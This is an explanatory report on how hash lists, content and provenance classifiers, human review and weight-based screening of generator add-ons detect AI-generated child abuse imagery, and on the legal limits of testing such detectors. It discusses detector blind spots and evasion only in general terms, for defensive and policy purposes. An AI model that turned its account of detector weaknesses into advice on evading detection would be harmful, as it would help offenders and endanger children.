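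A classifier may have missed an image found on the open web, but the site hosting it may never have used a classifier, or may have flagged the image without removing it. The count of 6,310 images therefore does not show how many times classifiers failed, and a fall in next year's figure would not show that they had improved.

The AI label in the IWF's records could help an authorised tester assemble a suitable test set, but the set would contain only images that someone had recognised as AI-generated. A classifier that found 90% of these might find a higher or lower share of the generated images that analysts had recorded as photographs.

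## How each layer of detection copes with newly generated images

Platforms, hotlines and police forces usually use several layers of detection. They compare files with lists of known images, run classifiers on the rest and send doubtful cases to human reviewers. Some also try to stop abusive image generators from spreading. A new AI-generated image poses a different problem for each of these layers.

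### Hash lists

Hash matching misses any image that is not yet on the list. Perceptual hashes, which change little when a picture changes slightly, can catch close copies of a listed image, but not new images.

Hotlines can add generated images to their lists as they find them. According to the IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, the charity regularly shares its updated list with companies and police, and companies can then block later copies automatically. The IWF keeps a separate list for images that don't look photographic. Computing's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images on internet reaching “tipping point”* reports that the labels on AI-generated entries can help police investigations.

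The IWF's hash list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, including 317,101 added that year, according to its *All-time hash data*. The AI-generated images and videos that analysts counted in 2025 would make up at most 2.5% of those additions. In the US, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports from online companies, also offers a hash list for AI-generated CSAM. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends such lists to developers, along with classifiers for images not seen before.

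Companies that run image generators can also check customers' uploads against the list. The IWF's *Generative AI Model Providers* advises this to stop people from using known abuse images to make new ones. Hash matching can therefore help prevent new images, but only if their creator starts from a listed image.

A hash list is more useful the more often people share the same picture. If 50 people upload one picture of a bicycle and a moderator lists it after the first upload, matching catches the other 49 uploads, but it would catch none if each person uploaded a newly generated picture. Generators make it easy to produce new pictures, so hash lists may cover a smaller share of generated images than of photographs, but the IWF's totals don't show how often copies recur.

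Listing an image also helps catch copies that a classifier would miss. A classifier normally gives the same file the same score every time, so if it misses an image once, it will miss every exact copy. One report from a member of the public can get the image listed, so that all of those copies can be caught.

### Classifiers that judge content

A content classifier can flag an image that nobody has assessed, but it may do worse on generated images if it was trained on photographs. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on general image-safety classifiers, which detect content such as violence, hate symbols and adult sexual material.

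*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight image classifiers, seven of which covered sexual content. The team used keywords to collect images from a large web dataset and an online gallery of AI-generated pictures. Three of the researchers labelled the images as safe or unsafe under 11 categories. After the team discarded images that fitted neither label, about 10,100 remained, none of them CSAM.

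The study reports F1 scores, which combine precision with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

A perfect classifier scores 1. The following scores are for sexual content, with one classifier in each row.

| Training data | Photographs and other web images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world images | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| Real-world images | 0.650 | 0.596 |
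| AI-generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| General image-language model | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| General image-language model | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| General image-language model | 0.674 | 0.866 |

Five of the seven classifiers did worse on AI-generated images. Both classifiers trained on real-world images did worse and the one trained on generated images did better, as one would expect if the training data were responsible. But one of the image-language models improved even more.

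The comparison is less certain because the two sets of images differ in more than their origin. About 36% of the web images and 44% of the generated ones were unsafe, counting all categories, and F1 rises with that share. A classifier with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% would score 0.81 on the first mix and 0.83 on the second. If sexual content followed the overall pattern, the true losses would be slightly larger than they appear. On the other hand, the gallery may have contained more difficult pictures.

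To separate these explanations, Qu and colleagues altered real images step by step to give them visual features common among misclassified generated images. They removed any version whose content had changed, leaving 17 originals and 153 variations. The three classifiers in this test generally made more mistakes as the alterations grew stronger. This supports the idea that appearance alone can cause errors, but the sample was small, and each classifier was tested only on originals it had judged correctly, so its accuracy could not rise.

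Agreement with human labels can vary widely between classifiers. A later paper, *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), tested three safety classifiers on 400 generated images and found that they agreed with human labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images. The test included no photographs for comparison, so the two lower results may be unrelated to AI generation. The classifiers may have used different definitions of "unsafe".

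#### What this implies for CSAM classifiers

Neither study tested a CSAM classifier, and outsiders have little information for assessing those in use. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that classifiers for generated output are hard to validate because their developers rarely disclose benchmarks. Even if a company has tested its product thoroughly on synthetic CSAM, customers can't compare its results with a rival's unless both companies publish their test conditions.

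The results for general classifiers suggest that the detection rate of the common two-part design could fall further on generated images than that of either part. Suppose each program in the red-bicycle detector finds 90% of what it should in photographs but 80% in generated pictures. If their errors are independent, the pair's detection rate falls from 81% to 64%, a drop of 17 percentage points compared with 10 for each program.

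Developers can train classifiers on generated images as well as photographs. Qu and colleagues did this with an image-language model, and it performed best of the classifiers they compared across five other datasets. For CSAM, most developers could do this only with lawful material, such as generated faces of children for the age estimator and generated images of adults for the other program. That might reduce the loss in each part, but it would still be uncertain how the two perform together.

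### Provenance detectors

A provenance detector judges only an image's origin, so it doesn't indicate whether the image is illegal. Many published detectors of this kind reported accuracies above 95%, which led Li, Yan and colleagues to test 11 methods under the same conditions (*Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, 2025).

Every method was trained in two settings, one with 72,000 images from a single generator and the other with 144,000 images from that generator and a newer one. The images in both showed only cars, cats, chairs and horses. The tests used 25 sets, each with equal numbers of real and generated images. One set came from a generator used in training, and the rest came from other generators, face-swapping programs, social networks and online art communities.

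In the second setting, every method found at least 94% of the AI-generated images from the familiar generator. The averages over all 25 sets were much lower, as the table shows for three of the methods.

| Method in the second setting | AI-generated images detected | Real images correctly labelled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 11.6% | 98.2% | 54.9% |
| Highest detection rate | 71.5% | 73.3% | 72.5% |
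| Highest accuracy | 63.0% | 96.8% | 79.9% |

Guessing would be 50% accurate, so the weakest method was barely useful. Even the most accurate method found all the generated images in one unfamiliar set but fewer than 1% in another. Adding images from the second generator to the training data raised the best average accuracy only from 79.2% to 79.9%.

The methods struggled most with face swaps, in which a program puts one person's face into a picture of another. On each of the five face-swap sets, the median detection rate was below 2%. The methods also did poorly on images from the internet, with a median of about 18% on the set from social networks and below 9% on the set from art communities. Some labels in the social-network set may be wrong, because Li and colleagues found its AI-generated images through hashtags such as "#aiart". They also removed unattractive and obviously fake pictures,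 which made the benchmark harder than a random sample but similar to the convincing images that people want to check.

Routine image processing reduced performance further. The highest detection rate fell from 71.5% to 57.4% when averaged over clean and degraded versions of the images. Most methods still labelled real images correctly, so they mainly erred by labelling AI-generated images as real.

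#### Cues in provenance detection

Provenance detectors can learn shortcuts too. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection*, describe one that seemed robust when it was published. The generated images in its data had a different file format from the photographs, and later researchers found that it relied heavily on traces of file compression. Similarly, if all the real images in a training set showed cars and all the generated ones showed faces, a detector could score perfectly by telling cars from faces.

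Removing such differences from the data still leaves the traces of particular generators. Xu and colleagues explain that an ordinary classifier tends to memorise the "fingerprint" of each generator in its training set and fails on generators that leave different traces. Retraining helps only after someone collects images from the new generator, and many people use customised generators or commercial ones that researchers can't easily sample. According to the review, nobody can guarantee that a detector will work on every future generator, though related designs may share some traces.

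Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Features*, tried to make a detector rely on those common traces. Before training, they replaced each brightness value with another, so that similar shades had very different values. This made the content harder for a program to recognise but preserved fine patterns between pixels. On images from nine generators, accuracy was 4.7% higher than with the best earlier method they compared. Randomly chosen replacement values worked about as well as fixed ones, which suggests that the improvement came from disrupting the content rather than from a particular mapping.

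#### When the origin of an image matters

Removal in the UK doesn't usually depend on whether a realistic image came from a camera or a computer, so waiting for a provenance result would only delay it.

An image's origin matters much more when police are looking for a victim. A photograph may show a child who is still in danger, while a generated image could send investigators searching for a person who doesn't exist. The worst mistake would be to dismiss a photograph of a real child as synthetic. The most accurate method in the benchmark mislabelled 3.2% of real images as AI-generated, and the one with the highest detection rate mislabelled 26.7%. If the most accurate method performed equally well on 100,000 confirmed CSAM images, 1,000 of them AI-generated, it would correctly label 630 generated images as AI but also mislabel 3,168 photographs, so about five in six of its "AI" labels would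 be wrong.

An AI-generated image can still show a real child, because some creators make new images of known victims. Many provenance detectors target fully generated images. Xu and colleagues exclude partly edited photographs from their review because those leave different traces. An "AI" result therefore doesn't establish that no child needs help, and police shouldn't set a case aside on that result alone.

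In the US, an image's origin can also affect which charges prosecutors may bring, as in the Seventh Circuit's decision on wholly virtual material that a defendant kept at home. A prosecutor who has to prove that an image shows an actual child would need stronger evidence than a provenance score, such as the child's identity. State law may come to depend less on an image's origin. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* urges states to ensure that their laws cover both AI-generated and digitally altered material, although those laws would still have to respect constitutional limits.

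### Human review

People can judge a new image without a hash or suitable training data, and they can consider context. *SafeVision* (2025) attributes human moderators' high accuracy to this ability.

AI-generated images have lost the polished look that gave analysts one clue to their origin, but their content isn't necessarily harder to judge. The annotators for *UnsafeBench* agreed almost as well on AI-generated images as on web images, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 compared with 0.49, though both values indicate only moderate agreement. But they set aside 29% of the generated images as impossible to label, compared with 13% of the web images.

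CSAM reviewers have a further problem with age, because they can't verify the age of an invented person and have to judge by appearance.

Reviewing every upload is impractical, so software usually decides what reviewers see first. *SolutionsForAI* (2025), a leaflet from Thorn, a US organisation that builds child-safety tools, describes this arrangement for companies that want to clean their training data. Hash matching finds verified CSAM, a classifier flags possible new material, and a person reviews the flags. Reviewers can correct false alarms, but they won't see an image that the classifier scored as harmless unless somebody reports it or they also check a sample of unflagged images.

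### Screening models before people share them

Another way to deal with new images is to find the software that produces them. Many people customise an image generator with a small add-on file called a LoRA ("low-rank adaptation"), which teaches it a particular subject or style. Most add-ons are harmless, but some are made to produce CSAM. A hosting platform can't safely check a suspicious file by running it, because the output may be illegal.

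The platform can't rely on the uploader's description either. Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute collected information on 63,288 add-ons from one large hosting site. Only 21% came with a detailed training record, and an uploader can leave out or falsify such a record. The researchers therefore looked for evidence in the add-on's numerical weights.

An add-on works by adding a matrix, Δ*W*, to the weights in a layer of the generator. In the simplest case, it responds to one pattern in the layer's input, *a*, by adding one direction, *w*, to the output. For an input *x*, this gives

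Δ*W* = *γwa*ᵀ and Δ*Wx* = *γ*(*a*ᵀ*x*)*w*,

where *γ* is the strength of the effect. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition recovers the direction *w* from Δ*W*, whatever the strength. Real add-ons are more complicated, so the researchers took the strongest output direction in each of several layers and joined these into one long list of numbers. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise an add-on's subject from that list, without generating any pictures.

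#### Data and accuracy

All the training data were harmless. The main test used 957 add-ons that the researchers had made, each trained on a single subject. Of these, 300 were trained on synthetic faces of children, young people or adults, and the rest on subjects such as birds, plants and animals, textures, or indoor and outdoor scenes. The proxy task was based on apparent age.

The classifier's area under the ROC curve, averaged over the three age groups, was 0.993. For two groups, this area is the probability that the classifier gives a random member of the target group a higher score than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the faces came from one dataset, so the classifier could not have been merely telling datasets apart. The same numbers could not be used to predict training choices such as the learning rate, so those choices probably didn't serve as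 a shortcut.

The score for "child" also rose steadily with the share of children's faces in an add-on's training data. This suggests the classifier measures something about the subject and doesn't just recognise two or three types of file. For add-ons built to hide what they had learned, the average across age groups fell to 0.83, still well above chance, and the result for children was 0.96.

A screening tool should also not flag unrelated add-ons. The age classifier made no confident errors on 627 add-ons about other subjects, but with a sample of that size, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.5%. At that rate, a site with 63,288 unrelated add-ons would have roughly 300 false flags.

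#### Limits

None of the add-ons could produce CSAM, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would find one that can. It also tested only for apparent age, not for sexual content. A platform that flagged every add-on with a high score for "child" would therefore flag lawful ones too, such as one for illustrating children's books. Adding a test for sexual content would help to separate them, but combining two proxy tests would raise the same doubts as it does for images.

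The researchers also had to train a separate classifier for each base generator, and their add-ons were simpler than many that people share online. They found two other moderately effective ways to evade the method, and withheld the details. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate a file further, but files with low scores could still be harmful.

Even a very accurate screen would not affect images already in circulation. It could only slow the production of new ones on platforms that agree to use it. But the calculation needs neither a description nor a generated image, so police could also apply it to files from a seized device.

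### Combining the layers

In a statement that OpenAI published with its child safety blueprint, the co-chairs of a task force on AI for US state attorneys general call for "layered defenses" that combine detection, refusals by AI systems, human oversight and continual adaptation. How much each layer adds depends on whether it catches images that the others miss.

Suppose a moderator wants to find 1,000 bicycle pictures in a collection of 100,000. Hash matching finds the 600 that are on a hash list. A classifier then finds 70% of the other 400, or 280 pictures, and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,000 pictures without a bicycle, or 990. Reviewers check the 1,270 pictures the classifier flagged. If they confirm 95% of the bicycle pictures and mistakenly confirm 5% of the others, the system ends up with 866 bicycle pictures and about 50 false alarms.

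If *k* is the share of bicycle pictures on the list, *d* the classifier's detection rate and *r* the share of its correct flags that reviewers confirm, the whole system's detection rate is

*k* + (1 − *k*)*dr*.

This rate is 86.6% in the example. If the list held only 100 of the 1,000 pictures, because people had just generated most of them, the rate would fall to about 70%. If the classifier also did worse on generated pictures and found only half of those not on the list, the rate would fall to about 53%. New AI-generated images can therefore weaken both the list and the classifier, even if reviewers work as well as before.

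Adding another classifier helps most if it makes different mistakes, which depends partly on whether it relies on different cues. In the original example, a second classifier with the same accuracy and independent errors would flag 84 more unlisted bicycles, raising the total from 280 to 364. False alarms would rise from 990 to about 1,970, so reviewers would open nearly 12 extra false alarms for each additional bicycle. If both classifiers relied on roads, they would miss many of the same bicycles. If their successes had a correlation of 0.5, the second would add only 42 bicycles instead of 84.

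Africa and colleagues found a small gain of this kind when they combined their method with an earlier one that runs the generator and examines its internal activity. On the seven harmless subject categories, the methods scored 0.976 and 0.986 separately and between 0.993 and 0.995 together. They evidently captured partly independent information, although both were already so accurate on this test that they had little room to improve.

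A provenance detector can make such a system worse if it runs at the wrong stage. If a content classifier examined only the images that a provenance detector had labelled as AI, detection rates of 70% and 63% would combine to about 44% for generated images, assuming independent errors. If the system treated every "AI" label as an alarm, it would flag lawful generated pictures of all kinds. Running the provenance detector after reviewers have judged the content avoids both problems. Investigators then get an indication of where the image came from, and a provenance error doesn't prevent the image's removal.

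## How detectors can be tested lawfully, and what can be published

A decisive test of whether a CSAM detector recognises abuse or only its usual cues needs abuse images that lack those cues. Most researchers are not legally allowed to possess or create such images. They can test a cow classifier by pasting a cow onto a photograph of a beach, but giving an illegal image a new background would create another illegal image.

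Lawful tests on ordinary pictures that contain a cue can measure how often the cue triggers false alarms, but measuring how far the detection rate falls when the cue is missing requires real abuse images. The false-alarm results can mislead on their own, because a detector that flags an image only when it contains both abuse and the cue will raise few false alarms on ordinary pictures but miss abuse images without the cue.

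### Who may handle the images

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) set out who may do what with CSAM, mainly from a US perspective, in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning.

| | General public | AI companies | Hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
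| Access hash lists | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train software on CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The exceptions for companies are narrow. In some cases, a platform may extract numerical descriptions from CSAM found on its own service and train a detector on them. Other countries have different rules. The UK, for example, bans training with the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID).

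None of these groups is well placed to run the whole experiment. The police have the legal powers but may lack the money or technical skill, while companies have the skill but not the images. Hotlines can give other institutions limited, secure access for building detectors, but may not test whether a generator can produce CSAM.

Kale and colleagues point out that other fields' arrangements for working with restricted data don't carry over to CSAM. Governments grant access to state secrets through security clearances, but no clearance level gives access to CSAM. Medical records are confidential, but researchers who work with them don't face the same limits on evaluating systems and generating examples.

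### The UK's technology testing defence

In November 2025, the UK government proposed a legal defence for people who test whether AI systems can produce abuse imagery. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the House of Lords heard that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they ran such tests. Parliament adopted the proposal as section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

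Section 111 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences. These include making or possessing indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children, possessing prohibited images, and a new offence concerning software made to generate CSAM. Others involve extreme pornography and intimate images of adults.

Under the scheme described in the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), ministers could attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover the scheme's running costs. The regulations could make breaching the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can then authorise individual testers without a vote. The Home Office wants this flexibility because AI technology changes quickly and a delay in authorising a tester could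 leave a gap in testing.

The defence is not yet in operation. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act passed, but it only gives ministers the power to create the defence. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues described the scheme as still being put into practice.

#### Does it cover detectors?

The defence in section 111 covers testing whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it or help create it. An image classifier sorts existing pictures, so measuring its detection rate seems to fall outside the defence on the ordinary meaning of the words.

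The government's descriptions also concern generators. The *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) introduces the amendments under the heading of testing AI models. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says ministers could permit organisations to possess image generators to test what the generators can do.

Some tests of detectors may still qualify. If a company uses a classifier to block illegal output from its image generator, testing whether the whole system can produce CSAM also tests the classifier. A program that screens add-on files for generators, like the one from Africa and colleagues, investigates what a file was made to do, which is close to the wording of section 111.

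The defence also extends to activities "in connection with" a qualifying test, which might include using a classifier to sort a generator's output. Keeping that output as a permanent test set for unrelated classifiers would be harder to justify. Under the Act, ministers can change the list of offences by regulation but not the definition of testing, so extending the defence to tests of stand-alone detectors would probably require new legislation.

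### The position in the United States

The US has no comparable defence. Mai and colleagues found no federal or state exemption that lets approved organisations test whether an AI system can produce CSAM. Kale and colleagues note that deliberately generating it is illegal even in a safety test, so developers either test with harmless substitute concepts or avoid such testing.

They urge policymakers to give vetted institutions a limited, secure way to test generators, and acknowledge that this would need strict rules to prevent leaks, misuse and harm to the people who see the material. Without this, an American developer can still ask a hotline or the police to run a detector on images those organisations already hold.

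### What standard safety methods assume

Kale and colleagues argue that most AI safety research relies on access to data, openness about how systems work, and freedom to provoke and study failures. Work on CSAM can rarely meet these conditions. The researchers list 15 open problems and mark 10 as affected by restrictions on evaluation.

They mark only one problem, detecting harmful requests and outputs, as affected by all four of the constraints they identify: restricted data, restricted evaluation, offenders who try to defeat safeguards, and psychological harm to people who view the material. An accurate classifier needs examples of what offenders do, which most developers can't obtain. Even organisations with access to CSAM have no public benchmark for comparing their detectors.

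Three of the other problems concern evaluation more broadly:

- **Assessing generators automatically.** Current methods for recovering a generator's training images rely on prompting it, which would break US law if the aim were to recover CSAM. Researchers who looked for models trained on CSAM to test other methods could also put themselves at legal risk.
- **Standardising assessments.** Developers and the public need assurance that commercial pressures, such as a product deadline, have not influenced a result. Scores on a safety benchmark may also reflect a model's general ability more than its safety, and a fixed test goes out of date as offenders change their methods.
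- **Auditing safeguards from outside.** Companies may have little reason to give auditors access. Some measurements also need data from several platforms, such as tracing circulating images back to the generators that produced them.

Model cards, in which developers describe an AI model and its risks, pose a further problem. Kale and colleagues checked 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a public card, and only two of those cards reported an evaluation aimed at CSAM. The other developers may have safeguards they did not document. Cards can help responsible customers choose a well-protected model, but they can also show offenders which models are poorly protected.

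Kale and colleagues consider the objection that child safety needs more consistent use of existing methods rather than new ones. This objection has some merit for image detectors, because detection rates and comparisons between groups of images are ordinary statistics that a police unit with labelled images could calculate now. The main obstacle is access. But developers still need substitutes for methods that involve creating new test images or looking at images that a detector missed.

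A legal exemption for testing would help researchers who study generators, but it would not solve every problem with existing methods. Viewing the material would still be distressing, and some survivors would still object to its continued use.

### When results on lawful data carry over

Mai and colleagues ask when results on substitute data support conclusions about real material. In their example, a team has built a tool to find generators specialised in CSAM but may test it only on lawful substitutes. Before giving the tool to an authorised tester, the team wants to know whether a strong result on the substitutes would also hold for CSAM. It might not, because a generator might represent CSAM differently from the substitute content, or offenders might customise their models in ways that the substitutes don't reproduce.

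The same question applies to image classifiers built on proxy tasks, the lawful substitutes used for training. Caution is warranted because accuracy fell substantially when Gutfeter and colleagues replaced real training images with lawful ones, and when Coelho and colleagues did the same with a room classifier's examples.

The effect of a stand-in dataset can also depend on the other training data. Gutfeter and colleagues tried training a classifier on lawful images before training it on hotline images. When the lawful images were all adult pornography, the classifier was less accurate on the hotline's images than it was without this first stage. When they also included everyday photographs, it was slightly more accurate.

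Detectors' scores on a stand-in set can differ from their scores on the real collection, and so can their ranking. Suppose three bicycle detectors find 95%, 90% and 85% of the bicycles in a stand-in set. If they find 75%, 70% and 65% in the real collection, the stand-in scores are 20 points too high, but the ranking is correct. If they instead find 65%, 70% and 75%, the ranking is reversed, and a developer who relied on the stand-in scores would choose the worst detector.

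To tell these cases apart, an authorised body has to run several versions of a detector on real images. Under the protocol from Coelho and colleagues, police test only the best version in each round, so evidence about the ranking builds up slowly. Testing a few weaker versions alongside it would take some extra computing time, but nobody would have to look at the images again. It would still involve further use of images of real victims, so the researchers should have a specific question that the extra runs will answer.

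Researchers can also study transfer with harmless categories by pretending that one of them is illegal. For example, they could build a red-bicycle detector without using any picture of a red bicycle, then test it on such pictures. By repeating this with many categories, they could learn which kinds of proxy task tend to work. Kale and colleagues used a similar design for generators. They trained image models on blond people without glasses and on people with glasses who were not blond, and found that the models could generate blond people with glasses.

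Such experiments can identify proxy tasks that fail even in easy cases, but they can't establish that a task will work for CSAM, which may differ from every harmless category in some important way. Mai and colleagues therefore also want authorised organisations to repeat proxy-based tests on real data, and suggest doing so under section 111. Section 111 fits their example of a tool for screening generators better than it fits an image classifier.

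### Disclosing a weakness

A good test may reveal a weakness that offenders could exploit. Mai and colleagues distinguish evasion methods that offenders already use widely from new ones that researchers devise. Describing a widely used method tells offenders little, but publishing a new one could give them a capability they didn't have. Publishing the detector, or the signal it relies on, is also risky.

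Computer security handles this situation through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it and delays publication until a fix is available. Mai and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't work well for abuse imagery. No organisation coordinates such reports for the misuse of generative AI, and some of the services involved profit from the capability that researchers want to stop. Telling the operator of an abusive image service how a detector recognises its output would help the operator avoid detection.

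The second reason is weaker when the flaw is in a detector that a platform or police force uses. The detector's developer usually wants to fix it, so private disclosure makes sense. But a fix may take much longer than an ordinary software update. The developer may need new training data that only a hotline can provide, and customers may keep using the old version after a better one is available. Confirming the report without creating illegal images also requires an authorised body.

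As a precaution, Mai and colleagues mention only evasion methods that others had already reported publicly, and they shared a draft of their paper with specialists in law enforcement and in policy on abuse imagery before submitting it. Researchers in this small field are also starting to meet regularly. Members of both Mai's and Kale's teams are among the organisers of *Child Safety in AI* (2026), a NeurIPS workshop scheduled for December. A workshop can spread good practice, but it can't replace a permanent office that receives confidential reports.

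### Open publication or vetted sharing

The main argument for open publication is that it allows independent checking. If only a detector's developer sees the test results, customers have to trust the developer's claims and may choose a worse product. Outside researchers can't find mistakes in a test they haven't seen. Developers are also under less pressure to fix a known flaw if it is kept secret, and offenders may discover it anyway.

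Supporters of vetted sharing point out that offenders read published research and help one another get round safeguards. Once a detector or a description of its weaknesses is public, nobody can withdraw it. Sharing the details only with approved organisations lets experts check the work at lower risk, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and they could exclude small research groups or critics of a product.

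Treating different kinds of information separately would resolve much of this disagreement. The following division would allow considerable public scrutiny while giving offenders little practical help.

| Information | Who could receive it |
|---|---|
| Test design, labelling rules, numbers of images and overall rates | Everyone |
| Results for each cue and types of image missed | The developer and vetted reviewers |
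| The detector itself | Vetted organisations, unless its release poses little risk |
| The illegal test images | Only bodies that already hold them lawfully |

A public report can describe how much a detector relies on cues without naming them. If a tester removed eight cues, one at a time, from pictures of cows, they could report that no single removal lowered the detection rate by more than 4 percentage points. Readers couldn't judge whether the tester chose the right cues, so vetted reviewers would have to check the list and say publicly whether they found it adequate.

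If removing one cue lowered the detection rate by 30 percentage points, offenders could learn from even a summary of the results that the detector has a serious weakness. The tester could first warn the developer and its customers in confidence, then publish the size of the drop after a fix or an agreed deadline. Without a deadline, platforms and the police may rely on the detector for years, unaware of the problem.

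### A workable route

The most practical arrangement is for researchers to develop a detector on lawful data, for an authorised body to test it on real images, and for both to publish aggregate results. This arrangement does not depend on section 111 if the authorised body uses images it already holds. The same applies to AI-generated CSAM, because the IWF already labels the generated images its analysts recognise, so nobody would have to create new ones.

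Before the real test, the developer should choose the detector's threshold and measure its false alarms on lawful images with and without each cue. The developer and the authorised body should also agree which cues to test and which results would count as a failure. Otherwise, the developer could pick whichever comparison made the detector look best after seeing the results.

The authorised body then runs the detector on an isolated server, sorts the images by category and cue, and returns only the number of detections in each group. It can't safely create edited pairs, but it can compare the detector's results on existing images with and without a cue. It may also be able to crop out the surroundings, as Gutfeter and colleagues did with the hotline's images.

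Their project shows that developers can do careful work under these conditions. They removed near-duplicate images by comparing numerical descriptions, without needing to see the pictures. They also made sure each test set included images from every category, age group and sex. Only 3% of the people marked in the images were boys, so a random test set could have contained too few to measure.

The developers still couldn't look at the illegal images that the classifier had missed. Authorised staff could partly make up for this by choosing a possible reason for each miss from a short list of neutral descriptions, such as "poor image quality", and giving the developers the totals. A detector that shows which part of an image led to its decision would also help. Gutfeter and colleagues consider such interpretable results essential for developers who can't see the data.

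A single collection may be too small to measure how much a detector relies on a cue. RCPD, the Brazilian police collection, has 837 CSAM images that show people. If a tenth of them lacked a particular cue, and a detector found 90% of the images with the cue and 90% of those without it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates would extend almost 7 percentage points in each direction. Combining five collections of the same size and mix would reduce that to about 3 points.

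Several agencies could therefore run the same detector and add up their counts without sending any images across a border. They would first have to agree on a common definition, because a collection that covers only children up to 13 can't be combined directly with one that includes everyone under 18. They should also publish each agency's results where the numbers are large enough, since a good combined figure could hide poor performance on one country's material.

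Each agency should also limit how often developers can submit new versions. A developer who sees the score after every small change can gradually fit the detector to the hidden test set, even without seeing an image. Keeping some images back for a final test would also guard against this. Fewer submissions would mean the victims' images are used less often.
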